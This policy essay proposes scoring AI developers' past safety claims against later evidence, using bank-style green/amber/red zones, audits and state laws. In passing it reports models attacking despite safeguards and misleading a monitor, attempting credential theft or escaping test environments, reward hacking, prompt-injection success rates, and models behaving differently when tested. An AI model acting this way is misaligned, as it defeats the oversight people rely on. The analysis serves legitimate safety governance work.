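The fairest remedy is to give every developer the same tests at the same time, as FAR.AI did with its 1,500 attacks. This can test safeguards on public models but not claims about a company's internal controls, which outsiders can't examine unless the company cooperates.

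For internal claims, a scorer could estimate how thorough each search was and correct for it. Reviewers might plant some known faults in a developer's records and see how many its staff find. If they find 30% of the planted faults, the scorer would divide the number of real faults they found by 0.3. On average this gives the right answer for both developers (3.6 / 0.9 and 1.2 / 0.3 are both 4), but it magnifies chance differences. At 30%, finding two errors instead of one would raise the estimate from 3.3 to 6.7. Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones, and a developer would have to let outsiders plant them. At the least, a record should state how thorough the search was, so that readers don't assume a developer was accurate when few errors were found because few people looked.

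### Claims that nobody has tested yet

The evidence about Anthropic's statements took between four weeks and seven months to appear. This range leaves out evidence that hasn't appeared yet, so the typical delay is probably longer. There has been little time for evidence to contradict a developer's newest claims, so counting them all as upheld would understate its error rate. If a developer has made 20 claims, eight of them in the last month, and two of the older twelve have been contradicted, its error rate is 10% across all 20 claims but 17% across the older twelve.

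Leaving out untested claims can bias the record in the other direction. One good jailbreak may contradict a safeguard claim on the day of release, but the claim can be upheld only after an adequate test or a period of use. Contradictions therefore tend to enter the record first, which will make an early record look worse than it should.

A scorer can avoid both problems by counting a claim, whether upheld or contradicted, only once it is a year old and someone has checked it adequately. The result would describe models that most customers have stopped using. An official deciding about a new release needs more recent evidence, so the scorer should list early contradictions separately without calculating a rate from them. Insurers use past reporting delays to estimate how many accidents have not been reported yet. AI scorers could eventually do the same, but they have too few cases so far.

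### One cause, many contradictions

The zones assume that claims fail independently, but many claims in a risk report rest on the same premise. The first claim in Anthropic's August report is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. As thezvi notes, Anthropic concedes that many of the report's other claims fail if this one is false.

Suppose a developer's 20 claims fall into four groups of five. Each group depends on one premise with a 5% chance of being false, and if the premise is false, all five claims are contradicted. The expected number of contradictions is still one, so the developer is no less accurate on average. But the chance of yellow or worse rises from 7.5% to 18.5%, and the chance of red rises from 0.03% to 1.4%, more than forty times as high.

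Counting causes instead of claims corrects this if the scorer also counts premises instead of claims in the total. The developer then has four chances to fail rather than 20, and one failed premise is enough for yellow. This is fairer, but it leaves a tiny sample. It also gives the developer a reason to blame every failure on one underlying cause, which is easy to do because almost any set of errors fits a vague enough description, such as "insufficient review".

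Banks had a similar reason to blame regime shifts. To limit such excuses, a scorer should group claims by premise when recording them, before anyone knows which will fail. The scorer could merge failures later if the developer shows that one specific fault caused them all, but should also publish the ungrouped count.

### Errors of different size

A filter that misses a few messages and a filter that stays off for eleven months both contradict a claim of full coverage, so a count of contradicted judgments treats them the same. The Basel count also ignores the size of a loss.

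A scorer could weight each error, say one point for a harmless gap and ten for one that exposed the public to serious danger, but would have to defend those numbers. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* finds the severity scales in AI benchmarks poorly grounded and recommends justifying them explicitly instead of relying on the designers' own judgment. Weights also make the zones harder to calculate, and one large error can outweigh the rest of the record.

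Counting serious and minor claims separately avoids the need for weights but makes small samples even smaller. Suppose a release depended on five of a developer's claims, and the scorer tolerates a 1% error rate for such claims. A developer with that error rate has a 95.1% chance of no contradictions. Applied literally, the Basel rule would put even a developer with no contradictions in the yellow zone. With so few claims, investigating each contradiction individually makes more sense than using zones.

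### Models that stay inside the company

When a developer withholds a model because it judges the model too dangerous to release, most outsiders can't check that judgment, so the developer gets no credit if it was right and nobody finds out if it was too cautious. The public record then consists largely of reassurances about released models. Banks have a similar problem evaluating their lending decisions, because they never learn which rejected applicants would have repaid.

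Anthropic's Model 2 shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell why a developer withheld a model. Axios reported that the company did not plan to release it, and Anthropic describes it as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. In a test of how well models could substitute for the company's own researchers, it scored 62.8% to Mythos 5's 50.3%, according to thezvi. thezvi sees several good reasons to withhold it. It may be too specialised for internal work, too dangerous to release, or likely to speed up competitors. A scorer shouldn't credit Anthropic with a correct warning, because it isn't clear that danger was the reason.

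Independent testers could examine withheld models under tight security. This would take up the developer's time, and each additional person with access would add some risk of a leak or misuse. A less demanding option is to wait until other companies release models of similar ability and see whether the feared harm is possible with those. That comparison is rough, because two models with similar scores can have different weaknesses. In the meantime, the record should list the withheld model and mark the judgment as untested.

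### Why a year without a catastrophe proves little

Suppose one reader takes a "very low" rating to mean a 0.1% chance of catastrophe in a year, and another thinks the true chance is 5%. A year then passes without a catastrophe. The first reader gave this a 99.9% chance and the second gave it 95%, so the result favours the lower figure by a ratio of only 1.05 to 1. Someone who had thought the two figures equally likely should now put 51% on the lower one, and only 62% after ten such years. Showing directly, with 95% confidence, that the yearly risk was below 0.1% would take almost 3,000 years without a catastrophe, and the models would have to stay the same throughout.

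A scorer has to use lesser events instead. The useful ones are steps toward the catastrophe that happen often enough to count. For biological weapons, they include periods when filters aren't running and jailbreaks that produce dangerous instructions. For misaligned models, a scorer can start with the eight routes to harm in Anthropic's risk reports. She can count unauthorised attempts to obtain credentials or leave a test environment for the risk that a model will copy itself out of the company, and unexplained changes to training data for the risk that it will corrupt its successors' training.

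Splitting a risk claim into independent parts can greatly reduce the number of trials needed to support it. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model to attempt something harmful, the access controls to fail and the monitoring to miss it, and the developer claims that each has at most a 10% chance of happening in a given situation. If the three are independent, the combined risk is at most 0.1%. Supporting each 10% claim with 95% confidence takes only 29 trials in which the event doesn't happen, so the developer needs 87 trials in total, whereas testing the combined risk directly would take thousands.

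But the three safeguards may not be independent, since Mythos 5's written belief that it was in a simulation both helped it to keep attacking and misled the monitor. If the monitor misses 80% of attacks when the other two safeguards have already failed, the combined risk is 0.8%, eight times the developer's figure. Testers therefore need to try the monitor on real attacks that got through, as Anthropic did, as well as on ordinary traffic.

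Lesser events are also weak evidence about dangers that nobody has listed. thezvi argues that dealing with eight known routes is good evidence about the others only if the developer hadn't prepared for those eight specifically, just as a test score means less if the student saw the questions beforehand. A scorer should therefore give extra weight to incidents that fit none of the listed routes, because they show how much the list leaves out.

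Counting these events could also discourage developers from looking for them. A company that improves its monitoring will record more attempted escapes even if its models behave no worse. The record needs to include how many situations could have led to an event and what share of them staff or software examined. Readers can then compare a rate, such as three break-ins in 141,006 test runs, with next year's if both searches are equally thorough.

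Lesser events contradict a rating of "very low" only if the developer has specified how many would. For example, it could say it would raise the rating if a model got past its access controls twice in a year, or if its monitor missed more than a tenth of staged attacks. Without such a commitment, the events can still weaken the rating, and reviewers can mark down its justification. METR did this with Anthropic's February rating for automated research before any harm had occurred.

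## Should a track record decide how far others rely on the next judgment?

A bank with too many exceptions must hold extra capital, which costs it money and covers part of the loss if its next estimate is also too low. An AI developer has nothing to set aside that would absorb a catastrophe, so a poor record needs a different consequence. That consequence should make the next mistake less likely or less harmful, and it should follow from a published rule so that nobody has to persuade the developer each time.

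### What could replace the capital multiplier?

The closest equivalent is a wider margin below a capability threshold. A developer with a poor record would have to add safeguards when its model came within, say, 10% of the threshold. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, recommend safety margins for every developer because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly.

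Even a small margin can change a finding. In Anthropic's 2025 trial of weapons planning, plans written with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as plans written without it, and the threshold was 2.8. A 5% margin would have lowered the threshold to 2.66, which the model would still not have reached. A 10% margin would have lowered it to 2.52, and the model would have crossed it. (Anthropic added its stricter safeguards anyway.)

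A scorer could set the margin the way the Basel Committee set its increases, by working out how far off the failing estimates were. If outside testers repeat a developer's tests and get scores 20% higher on average, the developer should treat its next score as 20% higher than it measured. This corrects for ordinary weak elicitation but not for a broken test. When other researchers raised Meta's cyber score from 5% to 100%, the gap was too large for any reasonable margin to cover. A percentage margin also can't be applied to a threshold that nobody can measure, such as "functionally substituting" for an expert, and Stelling and colleagues found that thresholds often depend on subjective words such as "severe".

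More outside testing before release suits claims about capabilities and safeguards, because testers can target the kind of claim that proved wrong last time. But testers are in short supply. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the pace of development and the soaring cost of computing power are straining the researchers who evaluate advanced models. A track record could help ration their time, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests the same use for FAR.AI's minimum standard for safeguards. Because more testing finds more errors, the scorer should calculate error rates only from tests that every developer faces and list the results of extra tests separately.

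Slower release gives outsiders time to find mistakes, but they may need a lot of it. The evidence about Anthropic's statements took between four weeks and seven months to appear, so a month's delay would have caught very little. It would still be a large penalty. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) puts the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days, and a month is more than a quarter of that. Such a penalty would deter carelessness, but it would also give developers a strong reason to hide mistakes. Delay makes more sense when it has a specific purpose, such as waiting for an outside test to finish.

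Extra audits are probably best used to check claims about controls. If a filter fails at a random time and the next audit always catches it, the fault lasts six months on average with yearly audits and about six weeks with quarterly ones. But the auditors have to look in the right place, and Anthropic's own staff had left the contractor platforms out of their assessment, so an auditor should start from a list of every route by which people can reach the models. Gomez and colleagues warn that frequent audits get in the way of development and safety teams. They also expect the findings of a model audit to go out of date quickly as jailbreaks and prompting methods improve, while logging and access controls change more slowly.

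The harshest response is to take the judgment away from the developer. Bank supervisors do this to a failing trading desk by making it use the standardised approach, which is a formula. AI has no such formula, and Ziosi and colleagues describe a notable lack of stable scientific consensus in the field. An outside evaluator would also be making a judgment and could be wrong, as AISI was when it predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. The evaluator's main advantage is that it gains nothing from a release. The developer should keep running its own tests, since it knows the model best, and the evaluator would decide what the results showed.

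The Basel Committee used one multiplier for almost every kind of failure because capital covers a loss whatever caused it. Each of these responses addresses only some failures, so the response has to match the claim that failed. For example, a wider margin doesn't help if someone forgot to switch on a filter, and auditing the filters won't fix a weak capability test.

### A three-zone scheme

The sketch below uses a developer's latest 20 tested claims and tolerates an error rate of 5%.

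| Zone | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No more than two of 20 claims contradicted, and none that a risk rating or release depended on | The tests that every developer faces, and a yearly audit of controls |
| Amber | Three to five of 20 contradicted; or one that a rating or release depended on; or fewer than 20 tested claims | Extra outside tests before release and quarterly audits of controls; a wider margin where a capability claim failed |
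| Red | Six or more of 20 contradicted; or a repeat of a failure that the developer said it had fixed; or evidence that the developer hid | An outside evaluator decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, and the release waits for that decision |

A developer with too few tested claims is rated amber because others have little to rely on. The Basel Committee treated banks with unproven methods in a similar way. Every AI developer would start at amber, since none has 20 claims that someone listed in advance and then tested.

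The amber response has to be bearable because careful developers will often get an amber result. A developer with a true error rate of 5% has a 21% chance of at least one amber or red result over three separate sets of 20 claims, based only on the number of failed claims. If a rating or release depended on five of the 20 claims in a set, there is also a 23% chance that at least one of those five will fail.

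At the end of August 2026, Anthropic would be in amber, like every other developer, because it lacks a proper record. It would also be in amber because its February rating for chemical and biological weapons depended on the false premise that its filters covered all traffic. Before the next release, outside testers would examine the safeguards against biological misuse. Auditors would check every quarter that the filters were running wherever people could use the models. Anthropic would not need a wider margin, because the failure was not in measuring what the models could do. Its weakened ratings of misalignment risk would not affect the colour, since only contradictions count.

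The contractors' stolen key, which gave access to Mythos Preview without its biological filters, would not put Anthropic in red, because that breach became known in April, months before the company announced that it had found and closed the larger gap. If the filters turned out to be off on another platform in 2027, the rule on repeated failures would apply.

The scheme might have caught the gap earlier if it had existed when Anthropic published its first misalignment rating in October 2025. A quarterly audit would have been due by January 2026, the month before Anthropic rated the chemical and biological risk "very low". An auditor who checked the contractor platforms would have found the filters off. Anthropic had no contradictions on its record at the time, so the benefit would have come from treating an unproven developer with caution.

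### What do current ratings score?

Several organisations already rate AI developers or their models, but the three ratings below do not compare developers' past judgments with later evidence.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies' policies and practices. For the July edition, seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, such as whether a company runs trials of how far its models help people cause harm, and how well it protects whistleblowers. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, says it cannot verify companies' claims and must assume that their official reports are truthful.

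The index's indicator for major safety incidents and companies' responses to them is the closest it comes to a track record. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the disclosures of July and August, so Anthropic's C+ for risk assessment does not reflect the eleven months without filters.

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would score 51%. A company could raise its score by rewriting its framework, but this would not make its past judgments more accurate.

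Gray Swan (2026) scores models on 17 benchmarks in its Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched on 1 December. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Google did best on another benchmark, where attackers hide malicious instructions in material that the model reads. Attacks on its Gemini 4 Argon succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

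Results like these could become later evidence about a developer's claims, but they don't measure the developer's judgment by themselves. A company that had predicted a 62.8% rate of reward hacking would have assessed its model accurately. The gap between Google's two results is also a reason to record the subject of each claim. The two models differ, but a customer would learn little about either danger from a single colour for Google.

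### Who could keep the record, and with what access?

A university or nonprofit could log the claims, since that takes only public documents and reliable dates, but keeping the log going is harder. Zach Stein-Perlman, who criticised developers' evaluation reports, ran two websites that assessed companies' safety work and claims. According to the Future of Life Institute, the sites' latest updates were in September 2025, before the incidents and corrections of 2026.

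Finding out whether the claims were right takes much more access. Gomez and colleagues divide the information an auditor might need into four kinds:

- structural, such as policies and organisation charts
- procedural, such as internal reports and the designs of controls
- operational, such as incident records and interviews with staff
- technical, such as logs, code and the results of evaluations

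The first two kinds would probably not have revealed Anthropic's filter gap, because documents describe how a control is supposed to work. The logs would have been little help either, since the faulty setting had also disabled the filters' logging. An examiner would have had to send a harmful test request through a contractor's account and see whether anything blocked it. Examiners who check claims about controls therefore need permission to run live tests as well as to read files.

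Developers have fair reasons to worry about leaks. Gomez and colleagues suggest giving auditors access in tiers, for limited periods or in a secure room. The record-keeper would need only the examiner's signed findings and enough of the evidence to reach a verdict.

Each kind of examiner has a conflict of interest. The testing company Gray Swan funds its public tests itself and has a published policy on conflicts, but it also tests models privately for AI labs, and it developed 12 of its 17 benchmarks with Nvidia. Rival developers have the skill to find each other's mistakes, and in the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. But a rival may exaggerate a fault, or overlook one in the hope that its own faults will be overlooked. Testing companies and rival developers can supply evidence, but neither should decide the verdicts.

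A government body such as AISI would depend less on the developers' money. It would still need their cooperation unless a law gave it access, and it should not grade claims that it helped a developer write. Taxpayers need not fund it. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that under Illinois's new AI law, each large developer pays a share of the state agency's administrative costs. A similar levy could pay for a record-keeper that no single developer could dismiss.

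### What would existing rules supply?

New laws will produce many of the dated claims needed for a track record. California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results, whenever they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. A developer that materially changes its safety framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which would help a scorer track reworded thresholds.

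New York and Illinois have passed laws that are very similar in scope and substance, except for Illinois's audit rules, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires large developers to provide their summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". A scorer could load these summaries directly into a set of claim records.

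The laws will supply much less of the later evidence. California and Illinois define a critical safety incident as one of four things:

- access to a model's weights, or a change to them, that nobody authorised and that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
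- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

As far as anyone knows, Anthropic's filter gap would not fit any of these. Its four break-ins probably wouldn't either, because the damage was far too small and the models attacked outsiders instead of deceiving Anthropic. OpenAI's escaped agents are a closer case. A state could receive every report the law requires and still have almost nothing to put in a track record.

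The public would see even less. Incident reports in California and Illinois are exempt from public-records laws, and the states will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027 in California and 2029 in Illinois. A state official could privately compare a developer's assessments with its incidents, but the reporting provisions of the two laws don't require anyone to do so.

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and give it whatever it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. Neither California nor New York requires this, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law, including its duty to follow its own framework. A developer could pass the audit with a risk rating that later proves wrong, though the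 auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail and might notice an inactive filter.

Under a California law signed on 9 September 2026 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), a state agency has until 2028 to write rules for designating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risk. No developer has to hire one. CIO Dive reported that a companion law sets up a state registry of AI auditors.

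In Europe, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI must give their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office, according to Stelling and colleagues. The office should therefore be able to tell which wording was in force on a given date. Gomez and colleagues add that signatories must have their risk management assessed and report the results to the board or an equivalent body. A company can choose its assessor. A board that had the company's track record could at least ask why an earlier rating had proved wrong.

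A record could also matter in California and Illinois, which prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable under the circumstances. An honest mistake like Anthropic's February rating would probably be exempt, but a developer that had already been wrong twice about the same control might find it harder to argue that a third assurance was reasonable. The fines are small for companies of this size. In Illinois, the maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that qualifies as large under the law.

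Developers' own pledges could provide deeper access than any of these laws. Anthropic has announced wider access for independent evaluators, and the Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic's framework with commitments to third-party audits. But the institute also reports in its index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development unilaterally. If a track record depended on voluntary access, a developer could end it by withdrawing that access when the evidence became unfavorable.

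### Will developers make vaguer claims?

Scoring a developer on its claims gives it a reason to write claims that can't be proved wrong. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks already use vague phrases such as "may consider" for important actions, including pausing development, so outsiders struggle to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. The bans on false statements may make lawyers even more wary of specific claims.

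A fixed list of questions would remove most of the benefit developers get from staying silent. Every developer would have to state, for example, what share of its traffic the filters cover, which test score would cross each threshold, and how long skilled attackers needed to find a jailbreak. The scorer would count a blank answer as an exception, as bank supervisors do for a day with missing data. This would be fair if developers knew the questions in advance. A developer could send sensitive answers to the record-keeper in confidence and give a probability when it didn't know an answer.

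The list would also stop developers from padding their records with claims that are certain to hold. A developer with three contradicted claims out of 20 is in amber, but if it could add 30 such safe claims, it would have three out of 50 and return to green.

Developers could still answer every question in vague language. When a developer doesn't say what would count as failure, the scorer should write that test instead. Most developers would rather write their own test than accept a stranger's, so this should make their answers somewhat more precise. This works if someone has the authority to require answers. In a voluntary scheme, a developer could ignore the questions and would suffer only if customers or officials cared that its standing hadn't improved. Public buyers could give developers a reason to answer by asking for a record before signing a contract.

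### Will the most open developers score worst?

Anthropic itself supplied the evidence for nearly every error counted against it, while competitors that published no comparable search for their own errors have cleaner records. A scoring scheme needs to give credit for self-reported errors, because penalizing disclosure would encourage developers to keep quiet.

The credit has to be large. Suppose a fault that the developer reports itself leads to *R* weeks of extra testing, and a hidden fault that outsiders expose leads to *H* weeks. If outsiders find a share *d* of hidden faults, a developer that cares only about delay will report when

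R < d × H

If outsiders find 30% of hidden faults, the penalty for hiding one must be more than 3.3 times the penalty for reporting it to deter hiding. If they find 10%, it must be more than ten times as large. For example, if the penalty for a reported fault is two weeks, the penalty for a hidden one must be more than 20 weeks. This is why hidden evidence leads straight to red in the sketch above.

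Credit for self-reporting should shorten the response but not change the verdict. For example, a developer that reported its own fault might leave amber status after two clean quarterly audits, while one that outsiders caught would have to wait until a full set of new claims had passed. If self-reporting erased the contradiction, the record would no longer show how often the developer was wrong.

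Crediting candour works for faults a developer has found, but it gives developers no reason to look for them. A company that never searches its transcripts finds no faults to report or conceal. Anthropic would have had fewer marks against it if it had stopped after its first, smaller search. Credit for candour therefore has to come with a duty to search. The list of questions could include how many records the developer examined and by what method, and a blank answer would count against it as it would on any other question. With that addition, the reply holds reasonably well, although a developer could still search carelessly.

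As a possible compromise, developers could report the details confidentially to the record-keeper, which would publish only the colour and the number of verdicts of each kind. Developers would probably disclose more on those terms, but outsiders would have to trust the record-keeper, and other companies would not learn which of their own systems to check.

### Does an old record apply to a new model?

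A developer may have judged 20 weak models correctly and still misjudge a strong one. Many of the early judgments were easy because the models were far below a threshold. A correct finding about a model at half the threshold is weak evidence of how well the developer will judge one at 95% of it. More capable models may also recognise tests and behave differently in them, in which case methods that used to work will fail without warning. Gomez and colleagues' point about audits also applies here, because evidence about a particular model goes out of date fastest.

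Evidence about how a company works should stay relevant even if its next model is very different. If its staff overlooked a platform, miscounted a survey or ran weak tests last year, they will probably make similar mistakes this year unless something has changed. The same mistake also does more damage when the model is stronger. A bad record is therefore a sound reason to check the next judgment more closely.

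A good record does not justify less checking. The Basel scheme works the same way, since a bank's multiplier never falls below the minimum, however many good years it has. AI developers should likewise face a minimum of outside testing that no record can reduce, and that minimum should rise as models become more capable. A scorer can also note how close each model was to the threshold, to show whether a developer earned its green rating on hard or easy cases.

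The objection therefore rules out using a track record to let trusted developers skip tests, but it is only a weak argument against using one to decide which developers need extra tests.

### Who settles disputes over verdicts?

Public scores lead to disputes. Mistral, which came last in the July index, complained that the institute's approach penalises companies that publish their models' weights, because their customers can add their own safety controls. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* also noted that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey.

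A track record would avoid some of this. Mistral's complaint is about what a responsible company ought to do, and a scorer can check whether Mistral's own claims were right without settling that. The remaining arguments would be about narrower questions, such as whether a test used the right model version or whether a jailbreak was bad enough to count. Writing down in advance what counts as failure settles many of these. A small panel could hear the developer's case on the rest by a fixed deadline and publish its reasons, including any dissent.

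Developers will fight a verdict harder when it has worse consequences for them. New York's and Illinois's laws rule out private lawsuits, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, so nobody could use a "contradicted" verdict to sue under them. But a person harmed by a model might still cite the verdict in another kind of case, and the developer's lawyers will know that. Verdicts on claims about controls and claims with numbers in them can be defended against such challenges. Verdicts on ratings such as "very low" are harder to defend because people can disagree in good faith about what the words allow, so a disputed rating should not change a developer's zone unless one of the specific claims supporting it has also failed.

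### Judging the process as well

An official deciding this week whether to rely on a developer's new judgment can use a reviewer's score for how well the developer justified it, since the outcome won't be known for months.

When the mark and the eventual outcome differ, the right response depends on which was bad. If a developer tested a model thoroughly and was still wrong, the scorer records the contradiction, but the developer may have little to fix. If a developer was right for poor reasons, as METR thought Anthropic was about automated research in February, it should fix its method before the next report even though its record is clean. In the sketch above, finding serious flaws in the reasoning behind a claim could trigger extra outside tests of that claim alone, without changing the zone.

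Unlike outcomes, marks for process can be swayed by a report that is persuasive but wrong. Scoring the reviewers too guards against this. If the claims they praised fail as often as the ones they criticised, nobody should use their marks. Under California's new law, when the state writes its rules for suspending verification organisations, it must consider conduct that reasonably calls their competence into question. A list of their past findings that later proved wrong would be good evidence of such conduct.
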